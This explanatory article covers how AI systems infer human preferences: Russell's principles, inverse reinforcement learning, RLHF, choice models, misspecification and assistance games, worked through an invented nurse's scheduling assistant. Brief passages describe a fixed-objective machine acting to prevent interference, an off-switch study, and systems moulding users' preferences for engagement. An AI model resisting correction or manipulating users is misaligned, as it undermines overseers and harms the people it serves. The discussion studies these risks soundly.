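# How AI systems can learn what people want when preferences are uncertain, pressured or shaped by disadvantage

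## What does it mean for a machine to learn what people prefer?

Preference learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a machine estimates what people want from what they choose, what they say and how they rate one result against another, then acts on the estimate. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal down in advance. A chess program does not need it because the rules of chess define winning, whereas a program that recommends medical treatment or arranges someone's working week does, because people could never list everything that matters to them, and what matters differs from person to person.

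The evidence of what people prefer is flawed because people make mistakes, hide what they want from others, and sometimes come to want less because they have had little. Nadia, an invented example, is a nurse whose hospital has offered her ten extra night shifts in the past few months, and she has accepted eight. She uses a scheduling assistant, a program that manages her rota. An eleventh offer has just come in, and the assistant can accept it, decline it, or do something less final, such as ask her.

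### Preferences, utilities and rewards

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists and psychologists now treat that ranking as something in the person's mind. But philosophers still argue over whether economists mean a mental state or a separate theoretical concept.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a higher number means more preferred. If the numbers record only the order, their sizes are arbitrary, and 3, 2, 1 works as well as 300, 7, 1. Choices involving gambles give the sizes meaning. Suppose Nadia prefers a whole day off to a free evening, and a free evening to a night shift. She can have the free evening for certain, or a gamble that gives her the day off with probability *p* and the night shift otherwise. If she is indifferent between the two when *p* is 0.7,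 the day off can count as 1, the night shift as 0 and the free evening as 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as if maximising the average of such numbers, weighted by probability. One condition is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

A reward function gives the numerical score that designers build a machine to maximise. In preference learning, it is an estimate of the person's utility function, and the estimate can be wrong. An assistant that gets a point for every shift it fills serves Nadia only to the extent that she wants every shift filled.

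Nadia's eight acceptances are revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices. If she tells a friend that she doesn't mind working nights, that is a stated preference. An idealised preference is what she would want under better conditions, such as full information and freedom from pressure, and nobody can observe it directly. Many preferences also never show up in choices. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, gives the example of Marty, who may have preferred that Hillary Clinton win the presidency in 2008, or that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico, though he could choose neither outcome. Similarly, Nadia may want above all for the hospital to hire more nurses, but she can't show this by accepting or declining shifts.

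### Russell's case against fixed objectives

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the best-known case for building machines to serve human preferences that they have yet to learn. In *If We Succeed* (2022) he describes the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. This works for route-finding and for Go. In other settings, he argues, people are very unlikely to specify what they want completely and correctly, and a capable machine will pursue whatever objective it was given and act in advance to stop anyone from interfering. He adds that mistakes in the objective have worse results when the machine is more capable. The usual illustration is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold without considering that this would include his food and his daughter.

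Russell uses social media as an everyday example. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that algorithms that maximise clicks will learn to make users more predictable, because predictable users click more reliably. He supports this with a magazine article he co-wrote, so the example is useful for explaining the incentive but is weaker evidence that the effect occurs.

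A machine could instead average over all the objectives people might have and pursue the average as though it were fixed. Russell grants that this is sound when no further evidence can arrive. When evidence can arrive, the machine gives up the benefit of learning more before it acts. Suppose the eleventh shift is worth +10 to Nadia if she wants it and −10 if she does not, declining is worth 0, and the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she wants it. Accepting is worth +2 on average, so an averaging machine accepts. An assistant that can ask first, loses nothing by asking and gets a true answer will accept in the 60 per cent of cases where she wants the shift and decline in the rest, which is worth +6 on average.

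In his book *Human Compatible* (2019) Russell put his alternative into three principles, which he addresses to the people who design machines:

1. The machine has a single objective, to realise human preferences as far as it can.
2. At the outset it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

Russell defines preferences as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", meaning a ranking of whole ways the world might go, with probabilities attached. Nadia's preference about Thursday night follows from how she ranks a tired, better-paid year against a rested, poorer one. The ranking also covers what she wants for her own abilities. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell argues that people do not want to become dependent and enfeebled, so a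 machine that follows the first principle would sometimes refuse to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces.

He deliberately avoids the word "values". When critics asked whose values he proposed to install, he answered that he would install nobody's, a reply Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*. The machine would learn a separate model for each person to predict which life that person would prefer, and would treat the predictions as uncertain and incomplete. The word is also ambiguous in the technical literature, where "value" can mean a moral principle or a numerical forecast of future reward.

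Russell defines behaviour just as broadly, counting choices, inaction, commands, requests, guidance, permissions, artefacts and social structures. On this view, Nadia's two refusals are evidence, and so is the fact that she has never asked for fewer nights. The rota is also evidence, because someone designed it to suit somebody's preferences. The broad definition addresses the complaint that choices reveal too little, but it makes the third principle harder to apply, because each kind of behaviour needs its own account of how it relates to what the person wants. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the book for his Alignment Newsletter, agrees with the change of model but thinks such an account "sounds extremely hard to get completely right". He adds that a machine that stays uncertain may let people correct its errors as they come up, but he is not convinced that this is enough.

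Researchers also disagree about how to turn the principles into mathematics. In the first attempt, the assistance game, a person and a machine share the person's reward function, but only the person knows it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the machine does not really learn preferences in the original formulation, and replaces it with a signalling game in which the person's preferences are the messages.

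### How a machine learns from evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for doing this and identified a problem they called degeneracy, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well. For example, a function that awards zero to everything fits any behaviour, because every action then earns the same reward. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb, picking the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

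Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought preference learning into everyday products, most notably ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgements, typically by showing an annotator two answers and asking which is better, and train a reward model to predict them. Third, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry model is the common assumption about how annotators choose. In its usual form, the chance of choosing answer A over answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where *a* and *b* are the answers' scores. If A scores one point higher, it has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and if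 it scores two points higher, the chance is 88 per cent. The chosen answer may still be incorrect, because the annotator only has to judge it better than the other one. On a rating scale with no midpoint, an annotator who has no preference records one anyway. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Bayesian updating is the standard way to represent and reduce uncertainty. The machine starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis about what the person wants. It multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed behaviour if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Russell describes watching someone take money from a cash machine. The obvious hypothesis is that they want cash. If they step back and repeat the whole process,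 that becomes less likely, and if a camera operator comes into view, it becomes far more likely that they are acting in a film. Russell expects machines to build a general prior about people from sources such as books, and to refine it for each individual.

### Three explanations of one record

Nadia may like working nights because they are quiet and pay extra. She may accept because the rota hangs in the staff room, where colleagues notice who says no. Or she may have stopped wanting free evenings because she never had them. The second explanation is preference falsification, expressing a preference one does not hold because of perceived social pressure. The third is adaptive preference, which a person forms by adjusting their wants to restricted or unjust options.

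Suppose that liking, pressure and adaptation would each give Nadia an 80 per cent chance of accepting any one offer. Each explanation then gives her actual record, eight acceptances out of ten, the same probability, about 30 per cent. The record is strong evidence against her deciding by the toss of a coin, which would give eight acceptances a probability of only about 4 per cent, but it can't help the assistant choose between the other three explanations. If the assistant's designers gave them starting probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, those figures would stay the same, even after a thousand more offers made in the same staff room, and the assistant's conclusion about why she works nights would still rest on what its designers assumed.

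The right action, meanwhile, depends on which explanation is true.

| Explanation | What Nadia would say in private | Help that fits |
|---|---|---|
| She likes the work | Nights suit her | Accept the shift |
| Colleagues are watching | She would rather not | Give her a way to decline that colleagues cannot see |
| She has stopped wanting free evenings | Nights suit her | Disputed: take her at her word, or make some free evenings possible so that she can find out |

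A different kind of evidence would help more than more of the same. Suppose the ward manager makes one offer by private message. Under the pressure explanation, Nadia has only a 30 per cent chance of accepting when nobody can see, while under the other two the chance stays at 80 per cent. She declines. The probability of pressure rises from 30 to 60 per cent, while liking falls from 50 to about 29 and adaptation from 20 to about 11. The ratio of liking to adaptation is still five to two, as it was before the message, because Nadia is sincere under both explanations and a private offer cannot distinguish them.

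### Preferences that change

The third explanation raises a problem that Russell lists among the open ones for his approach, which is that preferences are plastic and seem to change with experience. *If We Succeed* does not use the terms "preference falsification" or "adaptive preference", but its later pages come close to the second idea. Russell suggests that people form their preferences partly by something like inverse reinforcement learning, absorbing whatever preferences would explain the behaviour of those around them. A nurse who trained on a ward where everyone worked nights could have picked up her liking for nights this way. A machine could also gradually mould people into wanting what is easy to provide, and Russell compares this to the way culture and propaganda mould preferences to suit existing power structures.

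Russell admits he has no solution. He finds it hard to explain how a person could rationally change their preferences, since the change makes their future self less likely to pursue what they want now. He also asks whether the machine should serve the person's preferences from 2022, those from 2035, or some average over time. Current methods mostly don't address this question. Reinforcement learning assumes that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward, but Lambert points out that human preferences drift constantly, even during a long session of labelling answers.

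Shah mentions one possible way forward: the machine could learn meta-preferences, a person's preferences about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable. Nadia might be glad to grow fond of night work by getting good at it, but object to growing fond of it because an assistant kept filling her evenings. But the ward that shaped her view of nights may also have shaped her view of which influences are acceptable, and then the assistant faces the same problem with her meta-preferences.

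## Can preferences be inferred from the behaviour of people who make mistakes?

The assistant could learn from Nadia's refusal of the private offer only because its designers had already assumed how likely she was to accept under each explanation. Researchers use the term "choice model" for an assumed link between what a person wants and what they do. The model has to allow for mistakes, since people misread rotas, forget what they have agreed to and accept shifts they later regret. If it allows for different mistakes from the ones people actually make, the system will learn the wrong preferences.

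### The noisy choice model

Most work on inferring preferences starts from one formula:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × u(a))

The chance that a person picks option *a* rises with its utility, u(a), and β measures how reliably they pick what they prefer. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best option. Researchers call such a person "Boltzmann-rational". The Bradley–Terry model of annotators is the special case with two options and β = 1. Where a choice has later consequences, u(a) is the total reward the person can expect from it.

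With two options the formula becomes:

ln(P(accept) / P(decline)) = β × (u(accept) − u(decline))

Nadia accepts 80 per cent of offers, so the odds of her accepting are four to one and the log odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. What this implies about her wishes depends on β.

| Assumed β | Utility of accepting minus utility of declining | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | She prefers to accept |
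| 0.5 | 2.77 | She prefers to accept, and the gap is twice as large |
| −1 | −1.39 | She prefers to decline, and tends to choose what she likes less |

All three rows predict that she accepts 80 per cent of the time, so further offers of the same kind can't distinguish between them. Her behaviour determines only the product of β and the utility difference.

Getting the size of β wrong is often harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that a learner with the wrong positive β still ranks all possible courses of action correctly. It also proved that this is the only error the noisy model can tolerate if the whole ranking has to be right. A learner that only needs to find the best course of action can tolerate more errors, because it will succeed with anyone who is more likely to take the best action than any other. A learner that assumes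 people choose perfectly has no guarantee at all when they make mistakes.

The sign of β always matters, and its size matters too when someone compares people. If the hospital had one free evening to give to either Nadia or a colleague, halving the assumed β for Nadia alone would double the apparent strength of her wish.

### Why simple explanations do not settle the matter

Nobody seriously thinks that Nadia picks what she dislikes, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what justifies an observer in ruling that out. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, so any pair that would produce it is a possible description of the person.

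Armstrong and Mindermann's opening theorem has a one-line proof. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour, so the two together are a candidate explanation. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. They add a result from Everitt and colleagues that whatever a machine in this position does, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would lose.

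Scientists usually deal with an excess of hypotheses by preferring the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that generates a thing. Running a planner on a reward function generates the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs come very close to that limit:

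- Nadia wants nothing, and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce everything she does.
- Nadia earns a point for doing whatever she in fact does, and always takes the action that scores highest at that moment.
- Nadia loses a point for doing whatever she in fact does, and always takes the action that scores lowest.

Every sensible pair also has a mirror image, in which the reward function is negated and the planner acts on the opposite of the reward function it is given. The behaviour is the same, and the program is barely longer. The bottom row of Nadia's table is an example. A machine that accepted it would work to give her the opposite of what she wants.

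Most of the theorem's assumptions make the observer's task easier. The observer already knows how the person would act in every possible situation and how the world would respond, so more data can't help. The theorem also assumes a finite list of actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a person who follows a fixed rule. The rule can imitate chance, as it must to describe someone who accepts 80 per cent of offers. The part about simplicity depends on a programming language in which operations such as adding the minus sign take little code, and it can fail in a language contrived for that purpose.

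The claim that a sensible pair is *more* complex than the absurd ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that a sensible account of a person has to include how strong each bias is and in which situations it occurs, and that people disagree even about what counts as rational. I would not put much weight on the conjecture, because if it is false, the sensible pair merely ties with the absurd ones, and a preference for simplicity still fails to select it.

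They propose building in what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that no observation could supply. People constantly infer one another's wishes and largely agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Suppose the assistant's designers assume that Nadia likes more pay, other things being equal, and count an extra £50 as one unit of utility. They then offer her the same shifts for £50 more. If β is 1, her acceptance rate should rise from 80 to about 92 per cent, and if β is 0.5, to about 87. If β is −1, it should fall to about 60. A few dozen offers would be enough to identify the perverse Nadia, but only because of the assumption about pay, since a perverse Nadia who also dislikes money would accept about 92 per cent, the same as when β is 1 and she likes money.

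Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. These exactly opposite reward functions lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, provided that the names in the code meant what they appeared to mean, but human brains have no labelled variables to check.

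### When small errors in the choice model matter

Fixing a choice model in advance rules out the absurd pairs, but no fixed model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Designers will have to use an approximate model, so they need to know whether a nearly correct model yields nearly correct preferences.

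Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, there can always be a person whose behaviour differs from the assumed model by a tiny amount but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. The proof is contrived, though, because it uses a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions that the learner happened to record.

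The error in the inferred reward can be limited under two conditions. The evidence must single out one true reward function, and behaviour must respond to rewards in a regular way. In Hong and colleagues' example, someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla does not switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves. Under these conditions, the expected squared error is at most 2/c times the gap between the person's real behaviour and the model, where *c* measures how strongly the regularity holds, so halving the gap halves this limit.

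They checked this in simulations of short-sighted and overconfident agents, and then with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft on to a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from a program trained to imitate the players. Its estimate improved as its model of the players shifted from near-perfect play towards how they really played. This is encouraging, but the problem was easy because the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad. Nadia cares about money, sleep, her colleagues and many other things.

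Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are far more pessimistic. They object that evidence rarely singles out one reward function, and that Hong and colleagues measured error by numerical distance. Two reward functions that value a night shift at 0.001 and −0.001 are numerically close, but the first favours working the shift and the second favours refusing it. Skalse and Abate instead measured how differently two reward functions rank courses of action, on a scale from 0 to 1. On this scale, any mistake, however small, about the person's discount factor (the number by which each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward) can produce an error of about 0.5, which they regard as very large. Small mistakes about how actions lead to outcomes can do the same.

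An invented reward function shows how this can happen. It adds to Nadia's real preferences a bonus of 990 points for starting a shift and a penalty of 1,000 points one step later, when the shift ends. If her discount factor is 0.99, the penalty is worth 990 points at the start, so the two cancel and her behaviour doesn't change. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.99 therefore cannot tell whether the addition is there. But if her true factor is 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980 points, leaving a net bonus of 10 points a shift, which would outweigh a real preference worth a point or two.

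The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, including ones with a bonus and penalty like these, which few people would take seriously. They accept that the learner might succeed if such functions were excluded, as long as the true one was not excluded too. Hong and colleagues warn that a new environment can magnify small errors in a learned reward function. So small errors are most dangerous when the learner may consider any reward function at all, or when designers use the result in a setting unlike the one where the person was observed. Nadia's assistant would be safer to rely on for predicting next month's rota than for planning her move to another hospital.

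Large errors in the choice model can do harm without being contrived. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulations to compare a learner that knew the person's kind of irrationality with one that always assumed the noisy model. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead on a grid, and walked to a poor reward nearby because a better one was out of sight. The noisy model can explain that walk only if the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. When the learner knew the kind of irrationality, the irrationality sometimes helped it learn. Someone who makes more mistakes when options are close in value reveals how much better one option is than another, while a perfect chooser reveals only which is best.

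### Ignorance, temptation and engagement

One response is to build particular failings into the model of how people choose. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferring people's biases and preferences together. When a person doesn't know the relevant facts, the model has to separate what they believe from what they want. If Nadia accepts a shift because she wrongly thinks it pays double, her choice shows that she would like a shift that pays double, but little about whether she wants this one. She may also not know that she is allowed to decline. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan in which a mistake about the options open to a person was sometimes catastrophic for the inference.

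Most methods assume exponential discounting, in which each hour of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion, so a person's preference between two rewards a fixed time apart never reverses as they draw nearer. A large body of behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, which allows this kind of inconsistency, fits people better. In its simplest form, a reward worth V after a delay of D hours has a present value of V/(1 + kD), where k is a constant.

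Suppose that on a night off, an hour of videos at 10 pm is worth 4 to Nadia, being rested at 8 the next morning is worth 7, and *k* is 0.1. At noon the videos are ten hours away and worth 2, while being rested is twenty hours away and worth about 2.3, so she plans an early night. At 10 pm the videos are worth 4 and being rested is worth only 3.5, so she watches the videos.

Engagement, meaning what people click on and how long they stay, can therefore differ from stated preference even when nobody lies or chooses at random. A video service that learns from viewing time records only what happens at 10 pm. If the noisy model is fitted to that record, it will estimate that she values the videos more than the sleep, and a month of identical evenings will make that estimate more confident. A survey at noon would give the opposite answer. Russell criticised algorithms that maximise clicks for what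 they do to people over time, but here the estimate of her preferences is wrong even before the service has changed her.

A learner that uses the hyperbolic model can explain both answers with one set of values, 4 and 7, and conclude that she ranks rest above videos. That conclusion relies on the normative assumption that the undiscounted values are what she really wants. Someone else could say that the evening choice shows what she really wants and the noon plan is wishful thinking. No amount of viewing data or survey answers will show which interpretation is right.

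Combining several kinds of evidence, as Skalse and Abate recommend, still helps. By comparing the survey with the viewing record, the service can at least detect a problem that it would miss with either alone. But survey answers need their own choice model, perhaps with a term for social pressure, and combining the two sources works best when they do not go wrong in the same way. Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them by hand. According to Hong and colleagues, Rohin Shah and co-authors tried this in 2019 using behaviour from similar tasks, and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

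### People who do not yet know what they like

So far Nadia has had settled preferences, even if she acts on them badly. But in her first month on a new ward, she might accept a night shift just to find out what nights there are like. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied this situation in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, using a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts. The person learns how good an arm is by pulling it. A robot tries to help, but it sees only which arms the person pulls, not the payouts.

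Chan and colleagues worked out conditions under which the robot can succeed, and found that people who do better alone do not always do better with help. The robot's success depends on how much their choices reveal about the payouts they have seen. If someone repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one, she is playing crudely, but an observer can infer nearly every result. A more careful player who samples each machine on a fixed schedule may learn more herself, but the robot can learn nothing about the payouts from her choices during that time. An assistant would be wrong to treat Nadia's first ten choices on the new ward as settled preferences, because she is still experimenting.

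### What happens when ratings are pooled

Commercial systems rarely learn from one person. In RLHF, developers train one reward model on comparisons from many annotators. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects these comparisons but is not an input to the reward model. This includes who the annotator is, the instructions they were following, their passing moods and their errors of judgement.

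They proved that standard preference learning then ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to represent any set of scores. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, American aid for students on low incomes, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

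Suppose that 80 per cent of users are one point better off without the information, and 20 per cent are twenty points better off with it. Including it makes users 3.2 points better off on average (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1). But a comparison records only which answer a user chose, not how much better off it made them. Users choose the answer without the information in 80 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores the answer that includes it 1.39 points lower, the same ln 4 as in Nadia's case. The score would be the same even if the grant were worth 2,000 points to each poorer student.

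A Borda count is the same as a majority vote when there are only two options, but with three it can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 per cent of nurses prefer rota A to B and B to C, while the other 40 per cent prefer B to C and C to A. Rota A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. Rota B beats A 40 per cent of the time and always beats C, which averages 70 per cent, so the learner ranks B first although most nurses prefer A. The majority can make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, which cuts B's average to 40 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that annotators can have a reason to misreport what they prefer.

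Pooling is sometimes harmless. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average utility. Ordinary carelessness may work this way, but differences between rich and poor students affect some answers much more than others. In general, no method can recover average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because comparisons do not record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not claim that average utility is always the better guide. It gives great weight to extreme preferences, and they warn that serving whoever has the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

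Their remedy is to learn a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The training data didn't show which criterion applied to each pair. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, using prompts that people had written to trick chatbots into misbehaving. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data did so 25 per cent of the time. A model that learned a spread and judged each answer by the low end of it did so 13 per cent of the time. On harmless prompts, it picked the more helpful answer 66 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

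The spread also showed that something was missing from the data, because the answers could explain a smaller share of the variation in scores in the mixed dataset than in either half. That would warn a developer to look more closely, but a wide spread can mean that two groups want different things or that one group keeps making mistakes. A developer who wants to serve different preferences but correct for mistakes still has to find out which it is.

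## How can a machine help someone while still learning what they want?

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine learns what people want only by observing them. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* describes a naive plan for aligning AI that followed from this: infer a reward function from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, then train an AI to maximise it. Under this plan, the machine finishes learning before it acts, and people contribute only by behaving as they usually do. In an assistance game, the person and the machine act in the same situation at the same time, so the machine can help while it learns and the person can act in ways that make its job easier.

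### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game formally, with the person and the machine as its two players. It has these parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world. For Nadia, a state might record which shifts are open, which ones she has taken and how long she has slept.
- H is the set of actions open to the person, such as accepting a shift, declining it or writing to the assistant.
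- M is the set of actions open to the machine, such as replying to the hospital or asking Nadia a question.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One parameter, θ, stands for whatever the machine doesn't know about what the person wants, such as how much pay a free evening is worth to Nadia.
- R is the reward function, which turns a state, two actions and θ into a score.
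- P₀ is the prior, a probability for each combination of starting state and θ. Both players know it.
- γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1.

Chance draws a starting state and a θ, and only the person sees θ. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. The best pair of strategies is the one that maximises the expected value of the total

R(s₀, h₀, m₀; θ) + γR(s₁, h₁, m₁; θ) + γ²R(s₂, h₂, m₂; θ) + …

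where *h* and *m* are the person's and the machine's actions.

The machine's objective is always to serve the person, as in Russell's first principle, so if it notices that someone always makes coffee in the morning, it should not start wanting coffee itself. Because both players receive the same score, the person gains by teaching and the machine gains by learning, although the objective includes neither activity. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors later used a small game of this type to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. The definition assumes that θ stays the same for the whole game, so it doesn't cover cases where Nadia's wishes change.

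### From two players to one

Cooperative games in which the players know different things are hard to solve, because general methods take time that is doubly exponential in the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the problem by imagining a coordinator who sees everything both players can see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator tells the machine what to do and gives the person a rule, such as "decline if a free evening is worth more than £100 to you, and otherwise accept". The person applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator uses her action to update the probability of each possible θ.

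That leaves one decision-maker with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. The hidden part is manageable because only θ is private. With 30 world states and 10 values of θ, there are 300 combinations to track. For the same reason, the machine can play optimally without remembering the whole history. It needs only the present state and its current probabilities for θ.

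The coordinator still has to choose among whole rules, each of which gives Nadia an action for every possible value of θ. If she has three possible actions and θ has ten possible values, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to compare at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes the need to compare them all. Since the person has full information, its method can work out her action for each θ separately. This reduces the computation exponentially, and the method no longer requires the person to be perfectly rational.

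But no coordinator exists, and Nadia and her assistant have never agreed on what her actions will mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both players with one plan is clearly infeasible, and they leave open how two independent players could arrive at strategies that fit together.

### Why a good partner teaches

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does whatever is best for the task, as though nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this can be a poor way to behave when a machine is learning from the person. In their example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ.

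Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If she chose as though she were acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot would then conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own choice but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is her better choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone acting alone would do it only at exactly 0.5.

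They then tested the idea in simulation. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the available time, and the robot inferred from the route how rewarding each area was. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. Some simulated people were experts, who took the route that scored best. Others were teachers, who balanced a route's score against how well it represented the rewards on the map. In one illustrated case, the expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was and little else, while the teacher visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features of the map to learn about, robots with a teacher inferred the rewards more accurately and lost less reward afterwards. No people took part, so the experiment shows that teaching helps such a robot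 but not that people teach this way.

The teacher did best when the robot expected a moderate amount of error. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the route. One that expects perfection also learns less, because many reward functions have the same best route and the teacher cannot show the robot which one is right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do more than simply carry out the task. If Nadia notices that her assistant learns from refusals, she may decline a shift she would have tolerated, to teach it that she dislikes working Fridays. An assistant that takes the refusal literally will overestimate how much she minded that one shift.

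### When a question is worth asking

The machine can also start the exchange. Suppose the assistant is 70 per cent sure that Nadia wants Thursday evening free. A right guess is worth 10 to her and a wrong guess is worth −10. If the assistant acts now, it should keep the evening free, which is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average.

Now suppose the assistant can ask first, and her answer is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever option she wants. She might answer wrongly because she misread the date or was in a hurry. Following her answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points on average. That is 4 points more than acting without asking, so the assistant should ask unless the interruption does her more than 4 points of harm.

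If her answer is right only 70 per cent of the time, following it is worth 4, the same as not asking. If she says she wants the evening free, the assistant becomes more confident in the plan it already had. If she says she would rather work, the probability that she wants the evening free falls from 70 to exactly 50 per cent, which gives the assistant no reason to change its plan. Information has value here only if some possible answer would change what the assistant does. For the same reason, an assistant that was already 95 per cent sure would gain nothing from the more reliable answer.

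Two weak answers can be worth having even when one is not. If each of Nadia's answers is right 70 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, two answers in favour of working raise the probability that she wants to work from 30 to 70 per cent. The assistant should book the shift if both answers favour working, and otherwise keep the evening free. That policy is right 78.4 per cent of the time and worth about 5.7. An assistant that judged each question by its immediate benefit would never ask the first one, so the assistant has to plan several steps ahead. The calculation would not hold if Nadia gave both answers in the staff room with the same colleagues listening, because the errors would not be independent.

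### What changes when learning never stops

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and co-authors compared an assistant that learns a reward function before acting on it with one that treats learning and helping as a single problem. They argued that the second can ask questions when the answers matter, act safely in the meantime and keep options open.

In Nadia's case, the difference arises because holding an offer makes sense only if the assistant is likely to learn more by waiting. Suppose she is asleep after a night shift when the offer arrives, and the hospital will hold it until tomorrow. Waiting loses her 1 point, because she can't plan her evening yet. If the assistant holds the offer and then gets an answer that is right 90 per cent of the time, the result is worth 8 − 1 = 7 points, compared with 4 for acting now. A machine that had finished learning would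 never hold the offer, because it could accept at once if she wanted to work and decline at once if she wanted the evening free. Waiting would lose a point in either case, so it would also be worse on average.

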